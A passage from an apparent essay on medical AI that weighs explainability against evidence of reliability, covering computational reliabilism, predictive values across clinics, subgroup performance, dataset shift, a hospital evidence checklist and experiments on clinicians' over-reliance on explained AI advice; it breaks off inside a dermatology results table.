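A model's reasons can be useful to a doctor who has time to check them, so for her, Lack and colleagues go too far in concluding that people should be discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. If the paragraph about the blood thinner mentions poor kidney function, she can look up the patient's last kidney test, and if it cites a guideline, she can read the guideline. Those checks can justify or undermine the recommendation even if the paragraph doesn't show how the model arrived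 at it. Barez and colleagues would also keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient evidence of how a model works. A hospital could tell its doctors to read the text as an argument from an unknown author, and the hospital could separately find out how often the recommendations are right.

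## Judging a black box by evidence that it is reliable

A hospital can find out how often a program's results are right, without knowing how the program reaches them, by comparing them with specialists' findings or with what later happens to the patients. Some philosophers think this kind of evidence can justify relying on a black box. Their case depends on what "reliable" means, which patients the program is reliable for, and how long it stays reliable.

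### Aspirin, lithium and opaque programs

London's defence of accurate black boxes rests on a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *Lost in digitalization*, a 2026 essay on digital medicine, labels this the "proof is in the pudding" argument. It runs roughly as follows:

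1. Doctors may use a treatment that good tests show to work, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. An opaque program is like such a treatment in the ways that matter.
3. So doctors may use an opaque program for any task at which good tests show that it works.

London adds that medical explanations have a poor record. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know almost all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely know that much about a disease. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on women with breast cancer because they expected removing more tissue to make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

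Critics mostly attack the claim that programs are like drugs. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her reasons for choosing it, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the trials included very few people of her patient's age, she can take that into account. When a black box recommends lithium, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

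This objection is good against a program that chooses treatments but weaker against an eye camera, which a doctor uses more like a blood test. She knows why she ordered the examination, and she can find out whether the trial included patients like hers. Chan would allow black boxes when the doctor can confirm the result independently, or when the patient's situation is desperate. A family doctor who can't grade photographs could rarely confirm the camera's result, so the rule would exclude the camera from the clinics where it is most useful.

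Drugs and programs also differ in how well their results carry over to new places, because a program can depend on conditions, such as room lighting, that don't change the effect of a pill. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. One critic they quote describes a retinal program that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many photographs at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

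Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about a program's development and training data can reveal such weaknesses without an explanation of each result. They seem to be right that explanations were not the remedy in the Thai case, since a heatmap would not have helped patients whose photographs were unreadable. A week's trial run in that room might have helped them.

The comparison with drugs therefore supports black boxes only if hospitals test them wherever conditions differ, and if users know as much about them as doctors must know about the drugs they prescribe. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a doctor needn't know how a manufacturer synthesises a drug, but must know when to use it, when to avoid it and what harm it can do. London wants regulators to restrict each program to the tasks for which it has been tested, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions.

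### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is a theory of when beliefs are justified. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A person with good eyesight who sees a dog in daylight is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this theory to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. A large simulation can have more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so if scientists had to check every step, they could not justifiably believe its results. Durán and Formanek instead proposed four sources of evidence from outside the calculation: verification and validation, which test whether the software works correctly and matches the world; robustness analysis; the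 record of past successes and failures; and expert knowledge.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021, and Durán gives a fuller version in *Beyond transparency* (2025). Under this version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. An algorithm is reliable if it "produces true outputs" most of the time, where "true" means good enough for the purpose. Reliability is a tendency, so a lucky run of correct results doesn't establish it.

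Durán compares algorithms with microscopes. People trust what they see through a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject the observation. He calls the corresponding evidence about algorithms *reliability indicators* and sorts it into three classes.

*Technical indicators* concern how well developers have built, tested and maintained the algorithm. They include how accurate it is on new data and how well it tolerates changed conditions. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, lacked such indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent the overdoses that patients received.

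*Scientific indicators* concern whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It used a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which gave researchers more reason to take the suggestion seriously than a correlation alone would have.

*Social indicators* concern whether other people can test, dispute and correct the results. After the researchers proposed baricitinib, other doctors warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely agreed that it could be dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported its use in others.

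Durán uses a notorious network to argue that neither accuracy nor a view inside a model is enough to justify believing its output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained the network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found some real pattern in the photographs. Tracing which facial measurements led to the label "criminal" would still give nobody a good reason to believe it, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and conduct, which a face doesn't show.

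No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán admits he has no general method for weighing conflicting indicators. A hospital that finds a system's accuracy excellent but its choice of target doubtful must still use its own judgement.

### The indicators applied to an eye camera

For IDx-DR, the camera program described earlier, the evidence looks like this:

| Indicators | Evidence in favour | Still to find out |
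|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the trial, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the program could grade photographs from 96% of patients | How it performs with local staff, rooms and patients, including those with cataracts |
| Scientific | It looks for an established disease, using detectors for lesions that eye doctors recognise | Whether other eye conditions mislead the detectors |
| Social | A journal published the trial and the FDA examined the evidence | Who collects reports of missed disease, and whether outsiders can test the current version |

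The scientific evidence includes the fact that the program has separate lesion detectors, which is a fact about its internal design. Durán can accept this evidence because nobody has to trace a particular photograph through the calculation to learn it. But the theory then depends on some disclosure of a program's design. If a company published only its accuracy figures, the hospital would have much weaker evidence.

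The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a harder case for judging programs from outside. London thinks the model correctly predicted what the records could show, which was who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who could safely go home. He proposes testing a program on the decision it will guide. However, a trial that followed the program's advice might have exposed the mistake only after patients with asthma had gone home and died.

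Durán uses the same case to show that a statistically accurate model can fail on social indicators. Here it failed because doctors assumed it predicted everyone's risk under the same standard of care. But evidence from outside a model works best when someone already suspects what could go wrong, and doctors could object to the asthma rule only because they saw it in a readable model.

### What a positive result is worth

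The retinal trial's accuracy figures mean different things in different clinics. Suppose that 24% of patients have retinopathy that needs referral, as might happen in a trial that seeks out people at higher risk, or that 5% do, as might happen in a family doctor's clinic. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 87.2% and 90.7%, the results for 1,000 patients are:

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
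|---|---|---|
| Sick patients referred | 209 | 44 |
| Healthy patients referred | 71 | 88 |
| Sick patients cleared | 31 | 6 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 689 | 862 |
| Share of "refer" results that are right | 75% | 33% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 96% | 99% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the positive predictive value is:

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

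At 5%, this is (0.872 × 0.05) ÷ (0.872 × 0.05 + 0.093 × 0.95), or about 0.33.

These numbers are a problem for the idea that an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. In the clinic where 5% have the disease, the camera correctly classifies 906 of the 1,000 patients. A program that printed "negative" for everyone would correctly classify 950 but miss every case. Durán could correctly reply that such a program isn't adequate for screening, but then anyone who calls an algorithm reliable has to specify the purpose and the kind of error that matters.

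It also has to specify the kind of result. In that clinic, most all-clears are right and most "refer" results are wrong. A doctor who sees "refer" isn't justified in believing that the patient has the disease, but she is still justified in making the appointment, because an unnecessary eye examination does much less harm than untreated retinopathy.

Hanhart and Zohar worry about relying on a negative result when disease is less common in a clinic than it was in the trial. Lower prevalence alone makes a negative result more reliable, but sensitivity may also be lower in the clinic, perhaps because cases there are milder or the photographs are worse. Only a test on the clinic's own patients can show whether it is.

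### Which patients set the standard

If a doctor and a program disagree, computational reliabilism seems to favour whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that which one is more reliable can depend on the group of patients. One could compare them across the whole population, in the local community, among patients from a protected group, or among people with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison.

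Suppose a program and an ophthalmologist each assess 1,000 patients with retinopathy, 100 of whom also have cataracts.

| Patients with retinopathy | Program finds | Ophthalmologist finds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without cataracts | 810 (90%) | 738 (82%) |
| 100 with cataracts | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 818 (82%) |

The program is more reliable overall, but a patient with cataracts would be much better off with the ophthalmologist, so the overall figure is the wrong one to use for her. A sensible rule is to use the figure for the narrowest group the patient belongs to that differs in a way likely to affect the result and contains enough patients to measure.

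The second condition often forces a compromise. If a program finds 180 of 200 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, and its true sensitivity probably lies between about 85% and 94%. If it finds 18 of 20, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the plausible range runs from about 68% to 99%. A 75-year-old woman with cataracts who is photographed with an unusual camera belongs to several groups at once, and a trial may have included nobody in all of them. Hatherley is right that reliabilism doesn't always identify whom to believe, but it can still identify cases where the overall average is misleading.

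Location can also define an important group. Durán thinks a program may be reliable in one place and not in another. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose cancer recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. It would take more evidence than this disagreement to show whether Watson was right or wrong.

Patients and staff seem to recognise the value of local evidence. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø et al., 2026), a Norwegian survey about AI in clinical neurophysiology, found that 61% of staff and 47% of patients would have more trust in a system trained on Norwegian data. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, so the patient figure may not represent patients in general. Training on local data is also weaker evidence of reliability than testing on local patients, since a program trained on Norwegian data could still perform badly in Norway.

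### Whether the doctor has to know the evidence

Two family doctors might use identical cameras that run the same reliable algorithm. One has read the trial and a local audit, while the other is confident in her camera because it looks expensive. On Durán's definition, both are justified in believing a result because a reliable algorithm produced it, even though the second doctor would have been just as confident in a useless camera that looked as expensive.

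Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies the test of reliability to the way people assess an algorithm, rather than to the algorithm itself. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. On Ferrario's account, a doctor's credence that a system is trustworthy is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable way of assessing the system.

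Suppose a company installs the same camera in 100 similar clinics, and a year later the cameras in about 80 of them still meet the required standard. If the chance that any one camera meets it is 0.8, a doctor whose credence is 0.8 has it exactly right. A method of assessment is reliable if it usually produces credences close to the real chance:

|credence − real chance| ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error. If *ε* is 0.1, a credence of 0.75 is close enough, but 0.99 is not. Judging cameras by how expensive they look would often produce credences far from the real chance, so the second doctor's confidence is unjustified even though her camera is good.

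This describes the difference between the doctors better than Durán's definition does, but nobody knows the real chance, so hospitals have to estimate it from tests and audits. Ferrario's account also doesn't require a doctor to know that her method of assessment is reliable. She could be justified and still be unable to tell a patient why she relied on the camera.

Ferrario acknowledges that users can't run large tests themselves and suggests that they use certificates from auditors and other third parties. A family doctor therefore doesn't need to know every indicator, but someone at the hospital must know them and be able to defend the decision. The doctor should know who that person is and when not to use the camera. Certificates help only if the auditor's tests covered the version in use and relevant patients.

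### Two tests on hospital patients

In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alarm. They compared the model's scores for past patients with whether those patients developed sepsis. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and its AUROC was 0.63, compared with about 0.5 for random scores.

The study used past records, so it could not measure whether the alarms changed treatment or saved lives. But an alarm can't help doctors with the two-thirds of cases it misses.

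The MASAI trial in breast screening provides much stronger evidence, and its results favour AI support. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the usual way. In results published in 2026, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same. At those rates, screening with AI support would detect cancer in about 67 more of every 1,000 women who have it. The AI group also had no more *interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next and may include tumours that the radiologists missed.

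Because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. The trial also tested radiologists and software working together in a real screening programme. It does not show that women in the AI group will live longer, and the result may not hold with different software or in a country that organises screening differently.

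### The doctor and the program as one process

When a radiologist uses AI, the patient gets a single result from the two together. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) therefore applies computational reliabilism to the person and program jointly. On this view, a patient or regulator is justified in accepting the joint result if and only if the interaction that produced it is reliable. The interaction includes the rules for using the program, such as whether the doctor sees its answer before forming her own.

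One kind of evidence is *complementarity*, which a team achieves when it makes fewer errors than either member would alone:

team's error < the smaller of the doctor's error and the program's error

Suppose an ophthalmologist misgrades 12 of 100 photographs and a program misgrades 10. If they misgrade 7 when working together, they achieve complementarity, meaning they do better together than either does alone. If they misgrade 11, the program has helped the ophthalmologist, but the clinic would have had fewer errors with the program alone. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people with AI often did better than people alone. On prediction tasks, however, people with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

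Complementarity doesn't prove reliability. If the doctor made 45 errors, the program 40 and the two together 38, the team would achieve complementarity and still be dangerous. Reliability doesn't require complementarity either, since nobody could improve on a perfect program. Working together may also improve results on average but worsen them for some patients, or take so much time that the clinic sees fewer people. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat complementarity as one technical indicator among many, and recommend looking for gains that are large enough to matter, stable and worth the effort.

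The breast-screening trial didn't establish complementarity, because it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone. But it compared usual reading with AI-supported reading, which is more useful to a health service choosing between the two. An autonomous eye camera doesn't need a doctor to read the photograph, but it still depends on a person to take it, so a test with expert photographers would be weak evidence of how well the camera works in a clinic where a nurse takes the photograph after four hours' training.

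### Validating a general-purpose language model

An eye camera performs one task, but a language model can summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft letters, so no single accuracy figure could cover all its uses. Because Ferrario and colleagues define reliability for a particular task and way of working, a hospital could apply their approach to each use of a language model separately. Good results at drafting letters would not justify using the model to choose drug doses.

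Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft referral letters from the notes of diabetes visits. The clinic should first decide which version of the model to test, what instructions to give it and what information it will receive, and then keep these the same throughout the test. Two clinicians could then compare several hundred drafts with the notes and recordings of the visits, counting important omissions and inventions separately. The clinic should include difficult cases, such as notes that contain a mistaken diagnosis, because Afolabi and colleagues found that models often follow a wrong hint. It should also run some cases repeatedly to see whether the drafts change.

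If the clinicians find no dangerous inventions in *n* drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 drafts.

The clinic then has to test the doctors who will use the drafts. Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better than those without it, although the model alone outperformed both groups. The physicians had limited time and experience with the model, so training might have helped them. In another randomised comparison, clinicians did better with a language model than with conventional resources. Their accuracy was about the same whether they saw the model's assessment before or after making their own. That experiment used written cases, and the paper presents its findings only as a basis for further research.

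Together these trials show why a model's exam score can't predict what will happen in a clinic. A clinic could first run the model on real visits without showing anyone its draft letters, then let a few doctors use them while a colleague checks every letter, and only then compare outcomes in a randomised trial.

### When the patients or the program change

A test measures a model's performance only at the time of the test. Hatherley uses the term *dataset shift* for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. This could happen if a hospital installs new record software that formats the same information differently, if wealthier people move into the area and bring a different pattern of disease, or if a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to get tested for a rare condition.

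Makers can respond by updating the model, which carries the risks described earlier. The old trial is then only indirect evidence about the new version. Some developers propose to monitor a model continuously and keep retraining it on new data. No trial would then apply to the current version for long, so most of the evidence would have to come from monitoring.

*Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that black boxes "fail silently" when hospitals use them on new populations. A clinic with an eye camera can notice some failures easily by counting unreadable photographs every week and investigating any unexpected change in the share of "refer" results. Missed disease is much harder to notice, because nobody examines the patients whom the camera clears.

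The clinic can ask an ophthalmologist to grade a random sample of negative photographs, but a small sample is almost useless for detecting a fall in sensitivity. Where 5% of patients have the disease, about 0.7% of all-clears are wrong. If sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, that share would rise to about 2.3%. In a sample of 100 photographs, the ophthalmologist would expect to find about one missed case before the fall and two after, a difference that could easily be chance. In a sample of 600, she would expect about 4 before and 14 after. A clinic can improve its chances of finding missed cases by adding photographs from patients with cataracts or with scores just below the threshold, as long as it analyses them separately.

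Using AI may also change doctors' own skills. In an observational study at several centres, endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI after they had begun using it regularly. A change in the patients could explain some of this drop, and a prospective trial that later withdrew the AI found no such decline. Hospitals should still measure how well staff perform without AI, particularly if they would have to work without it during a breakdown.

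### Fairness and values

Ferrario and colleagues include fairness in all three classes of indicator. Error rates for different groups are technical evidence, the choice of what to predict is a scientific matter, and regular audits with someone responsible for correcting problems are social evidence. Checking these indicators would catch the fault in Optum's software, which predicted patients' healthcare costs instead of their need for care.

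But we can't determine what fairness requires from accuracy data, however much we have. Suppose the eye camera has the same sensitivity and specificity in two communities, and 24% of patients have retinopathy in one and 5% in the other. Sick patients are equally likely to be referred in either community, and healthy patients are equally likely to be wrongly referred. Yet a "refer" result is right 75% of the time in the first community and 33% in the second. The company could change the threshold for the second community to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more of the sick patients there. Someone has to decide whether it matters more that equally sick or healthy patients have the same chance of referral, or that a referral is equally likely to be right in both communities.

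Setting any threshold involves a similar decision, and a reliable program applies that decision consistently, whether or not patients would agree with it. A hospital should therefore record who chose the threshold and why.

When a program helps to ration care, people may also be owed a fair procedure. *“Just” accuracy?* responds to London by arguing that procedural fairness in allocating medical resources requires explainability. If a program ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed, the family of the patient ranked second could reasonably want to know why, so that they could challenge a mistaken fact or an unfair criterion. An accuracy figure wouldn't let them do that. This argument applies less to the eye camera, unless the clinic has so few appointments that the camera's score decides who gets one.

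### Evidence to request

A hospital can use this checklist for a screening camera, a sepsis alarm or one defined use of a language model. Before deployment, it should ask for:

| Evidence | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| A written statement of the task, the intended patients and the situations in which staff should not use the program | The maker describes a general ability, such as "supports diagnosis" |
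| An outside test of the exact version on sale | Only the maker has tested it, or only on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data |
| Sensitivity, specificity and the number of cases without a usable result | The maker reports only an AUROC, or leaves out unreadable cases |
| Predictive values recalculated for local patients | The figures come from a group with much more disease |
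| Results for relevant groups, with the number of patients in each | A good average hides a group that is small or missing |
| The reasons for the choice of target and threshold | The program predicts a substitute, such as cost, or nobody can say who set the threshold |
| A trial run on site, with results hidden from the staff treating the patients | Local equipment, lighting or records differ from those in the published test |
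| A comparison of staff using the program with usual care, randomised if the stakes are high | The maker has tested only the program alone |

After deployment, it should ask for:

| Evidence | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Weekly counts of results, unusable cases and staff overrides | A sudden change that nobody has investigated |
| Regular expert checks of positive and negative results, with samples large enough to detect a serious decline | Staff check only the cases that the program flagged |
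| Error rates by patient group, site and type of equipment | One group or clinic has many more errors than the others |
| Notice of every update, with a new test before staff use it | The maker changes the program without warning, or cites the trial of an older version |
| A record of complaints and missed cases, shared with the maker and regulator | Reports disappear into separate files at separate clinics |
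| Periodic checks of how staff perform without the program | Staff could not manage safely if it stopped working |
| Written limits at which a named person must suspend the program | Nobody has the authority to turn it off |

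## Checking whether explanations lead to well-placed trust

Even with this evidence of reliability, a hospital may still be told that its doctors won't trust a program without explanations. The belief that explainability fosters trust is widespread. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, found versions of it in Google's advice to developers, in an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* and in a statement by NIST, the US standards agency.

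A hospital needs explanations that help doctors follow a program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Increased trust alone is no reason for a hospital to want explanations, because good advertising also increases trust. Philosophers have worked out what well-placed trust would require, and experiments have tested whether explanations produce it.

### Ferrario and Loi's condition

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as reliance with reduced monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if:

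1. explanations justify the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, and
2. because of that belief, the user monitors the system less.

The belief has to cause the reduction in monitoring. Ferrario and Loi imagine a doctor who has read about a program's excellent test results and rightly believes it is trustworthy. He would still like to check its outputs, but he isn't free to. He monitors very little, but his belief isn't the reason, so he doesn't trust the program in their sense.

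Combining the belief with the monitoring gives four cases:

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a justified belief that the program is trustworthy | A trained doctor has used the program many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers | A careful doctor thinks the program does what it promises, but only if someone watches for obvious errors |
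| Has no such belief | An enthusiast relies on colleagues' casual praise or on how easy the program is to use | A doctor who started the job a few days ago has never used the program and checks everything |

Only the trained doctor has the kind of trust that explanations are supposed to foster. If explanations turned the newcomer into an enthusiast, she would report more trust in a survey, but her patients would be less well protected.

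### Why explanations may not help a doctor trust a program

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can meet their condition for the doctor who uses the program. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A doctor's trust in a program is justified by evidence that the program is reliable.
2. Tests on many varied cases provide this evidence without any explanations.
3. In the clinic, explanations are useful for deciding whether a suspicious result is an error.
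4. Examining a result in this way is a form of monitoring.
5. So a doctor who makes good use of explanations monitors the program more, which means that she trusts it less.

Developers also use explanations to find and correct faults, which makes a program more reliable. Ferrario and Loi reply that the improved program's test results then justify trusting it, and that a doctor doesn't need to know how the engineers found the faults. They think it would be a mistake to consider an explainable model tested on a few cases more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more.

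This reply works only if the tests can detect the fault, and tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

One could also object that checking a program's explanations now can justify trusting it later. Ferrario and Loi answer that explanations can increase later trust only by leading to a more reliable program, which separate tests must confirm. That seems too strict. Suppose an ophthalmologist studies 200 heatmaps and learns that a retinal program mistakes old laser scars for disease. She now has good reason to check photographs with scars and spend less time on the others, even though the program has not changed.

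### Trusting the clinician and the program together

Patients often depend on a doctor who uses AI, not on the AI alone. Ferrario and Loi call the doctor and the AI together the "AI-user dyad" and think explanations can help the public trust this pair. Even a reliable program makes some mistakes, and a doctor who understands it better may be more likely to doubt its wrong results. The pair would then make fewer errors, and patients would have a good reason to monitor it less, for example by not seeking a second opinion. This means the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust doctors not to trust the AI completely.

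In their example, a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. She hesitates to overrule the program, because it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. A heatmap then shows that the result depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion. She concludes that those pixels probably have nothing to do with cancer and follows her own judgement.

Her reasoning is sound only if the heatmap has fidelity. For example, a doctor using the brain-scan networks that Akter and colleagues tested might have rejected every pituitary tumour result for which the heatmap's brightest point was outside the tumour. She would then have rejected more than 87% of the pituitary tumour results, and nearly all of the rejected results would have been correct.

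A hospital could avoid the question of fidelity by measuring how often each doctor is right when using the program. Ferrario and Loi think such data are hard to produce and unlikely to reach patients, partly because a bad result would stigmatise the doctor and the hospital. They therefore suggest explainability as a substitute for direct evidence of how well the doctor and program perform together. It is a good substitute only if explanations help doctors catch errors, which Ferrario and Loi leave for experiments to test. Explainability is also of little use to a family doctor with an eye camera, who can't judge a heatmap.

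### Trust caused by trustworthiness

Ferrario and Loi take the causal part of their condition from a 2021 account of trust in AI by Alon Jacovi and colleagues. Jacovi and colleagues define trust in relation to a "contract", a stated function that the AI should perform, such as detecting retinopathy equally well in all ethnic groups. They call trust *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness causes it.

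An experiment can test whether trust is well placed by changing a program's trustworthiness and observing whether people's trust changes. Researchers could give half the radiologists in a group a program that is right 95% of the time, and the other half an identical-looking program that is right 70% of the time. If both groups rely on their programs equally, something other than trustworthiness is causing the trust. Running the test with and without explanations would show whether explanations make people's trust more sensitive to trustworthiness.

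Trust can be justified without being warranted. Suppose a doctor trusts an eye camera because she has read a good trial of it, but the maker has since replaced the software without telling anyone. The new version happens to be just as accurate. Her belief that the camera is accurate is justified and true, but she would have believed this even if the new version had been useless.

Ferrario and Loi point out that warranted trust can still be excessive. Radiologists who followed the better program 99% of the time and the worse one 95% of the time would be responding to the difference in quality, but they would be following far too much bad advice.

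Some explanations fail the causal test by design. Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it contains no useful information but persuades people because it looks informative. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested an extreme case outside medicine and found that more information in an explanation led people to support a discriminatory model. Such explanations can be accurate and still mislead, because people take detail as a sign of quality.

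### Whether trust requires interpretability at all

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in AI. What people need, in Shen's view, is to be able to run the model on any input they choose and see what comes out. The argument treats AI as a tool with no motives, so the only question is how it will behave:

trustworthiness score = P(the program fulfils its contract | evidence about its behaviour)

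The score is a probability between 0 and 1. The evidence comes from what Shen calls *behaviour certificates*, which include test results on new kinds of patients and mathematical proofs about what a model can do. Such evidence can come from examining a model's workings or from running it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as the device proves reliable.

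The pneumonia model supports part of this argument. Its readable form was not enough to expose the problem, because someone still had to know that asthma is dangerous. The readable form may not have been necessary either, since anyone who could run the neural network at will could have entered the same patient with and without asthma and seen that adding asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

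But that person would have had to think of testing asthma. With 50 facts about each patient, there are 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs of changes to try. A readable model shows patterns that nobody thought to look for. Shen accepts a similar point, saying that interpretability reduces the data needed and helps when people can't specify in advance everything they want from a model. Shen also names a drawback, which is the new problem of deciding whether to trust the explanation.

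Most doctors can't run a program at will, since they see one result for each patient. Someone at the hospital or the regulator has to experiment with the program and pass on what they find.

### Counting good and bad reliance

To find out whether explanations lead to well-placed trust, researchers have to count how often people follow correct advice and, separately, how often they follow incorrect advice. For example, if a clinician uses an AI system for 100 cases and the system is right in 80 of them, researchers would count how often the clinician followed its advice in those 80 cases and how often in the other 20.

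| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Follows advice overall | 88 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Makes the correct decision | 84 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The last row assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer and that rejecting correct advice never does. This is true of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. Without explanations, the clinician is right in the 76 cases where she follows correct advice and the 8 where she rejects wrong advice. With explanations, the corresponding numbers are 79 and 4.

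Her trust rises while her decisions get slightly worse. *Under-reliance*, the share of correct advice she rejects, falls from 5% to about 1%. *Over-reliance*, the share of wrong advice she follows, rises from 60% to 80%. She was 35 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice before she had explanations, and is only 19 points more likely with them, so she has become worse at telling good advice from bad.

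The same change in behaviour could improve her decisions if the system were more accurate. If it were right in 90 of 100 cases and she followed correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise her correct decisions from about 89.5 to 91. Explanations start to improve her decisions once the system is right about 84% of the time. An experimenter who sets the AI's accuracy at 80% may therefore reach a different conclusion about whether explanations help from one who sets it at 90%, even if the participants behave identically.

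Rejecting wrong advice helps less when there are many possible diagnoses, because the doctor may replace one wrong diagnosis with another. If she found the right answer only half the time after rejecting wrong advice, the original figures would give 80 correct decisions without explanations and 81 with them.

These totals count all errors equally, although missing a haemorrhage is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A hospital should therefore look at the two kinds of reliance separately and check which patients each one harms.

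Some experiments can't provide the necessary numbers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. Other experiments compare explained advice with no advice, so they can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction. Predictions can help a lot on their own. For *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, and the predictions alone reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days.

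### A biased model with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, is the experiment closest to Jacovi's causal test. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without explanations. Two of the cases had no AI input, to give a baseline, and six came with a prediction.

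Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians some predictions from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm.

If the explanations had produced warranted trust, the clinicians who saw them should have relied less on the biased model and lost less accuracy. This is good evidence that image explanations do not reliably reveal a model's bias to busy clinicians. It is weaker evidence about long-term use, because each clinician saw only a few predictions. A clinician who used the biased model for months and learned what happened to the patients might notice a pattern. The 4.4-point gain from explained predictions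 is measured against using no AI, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Explanations of skin images for the public and for doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the effect of an explanation depends on who reads it. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four forms: with only a confidence score, with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from a language model.

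AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes for each form, in percentage points, were:

| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

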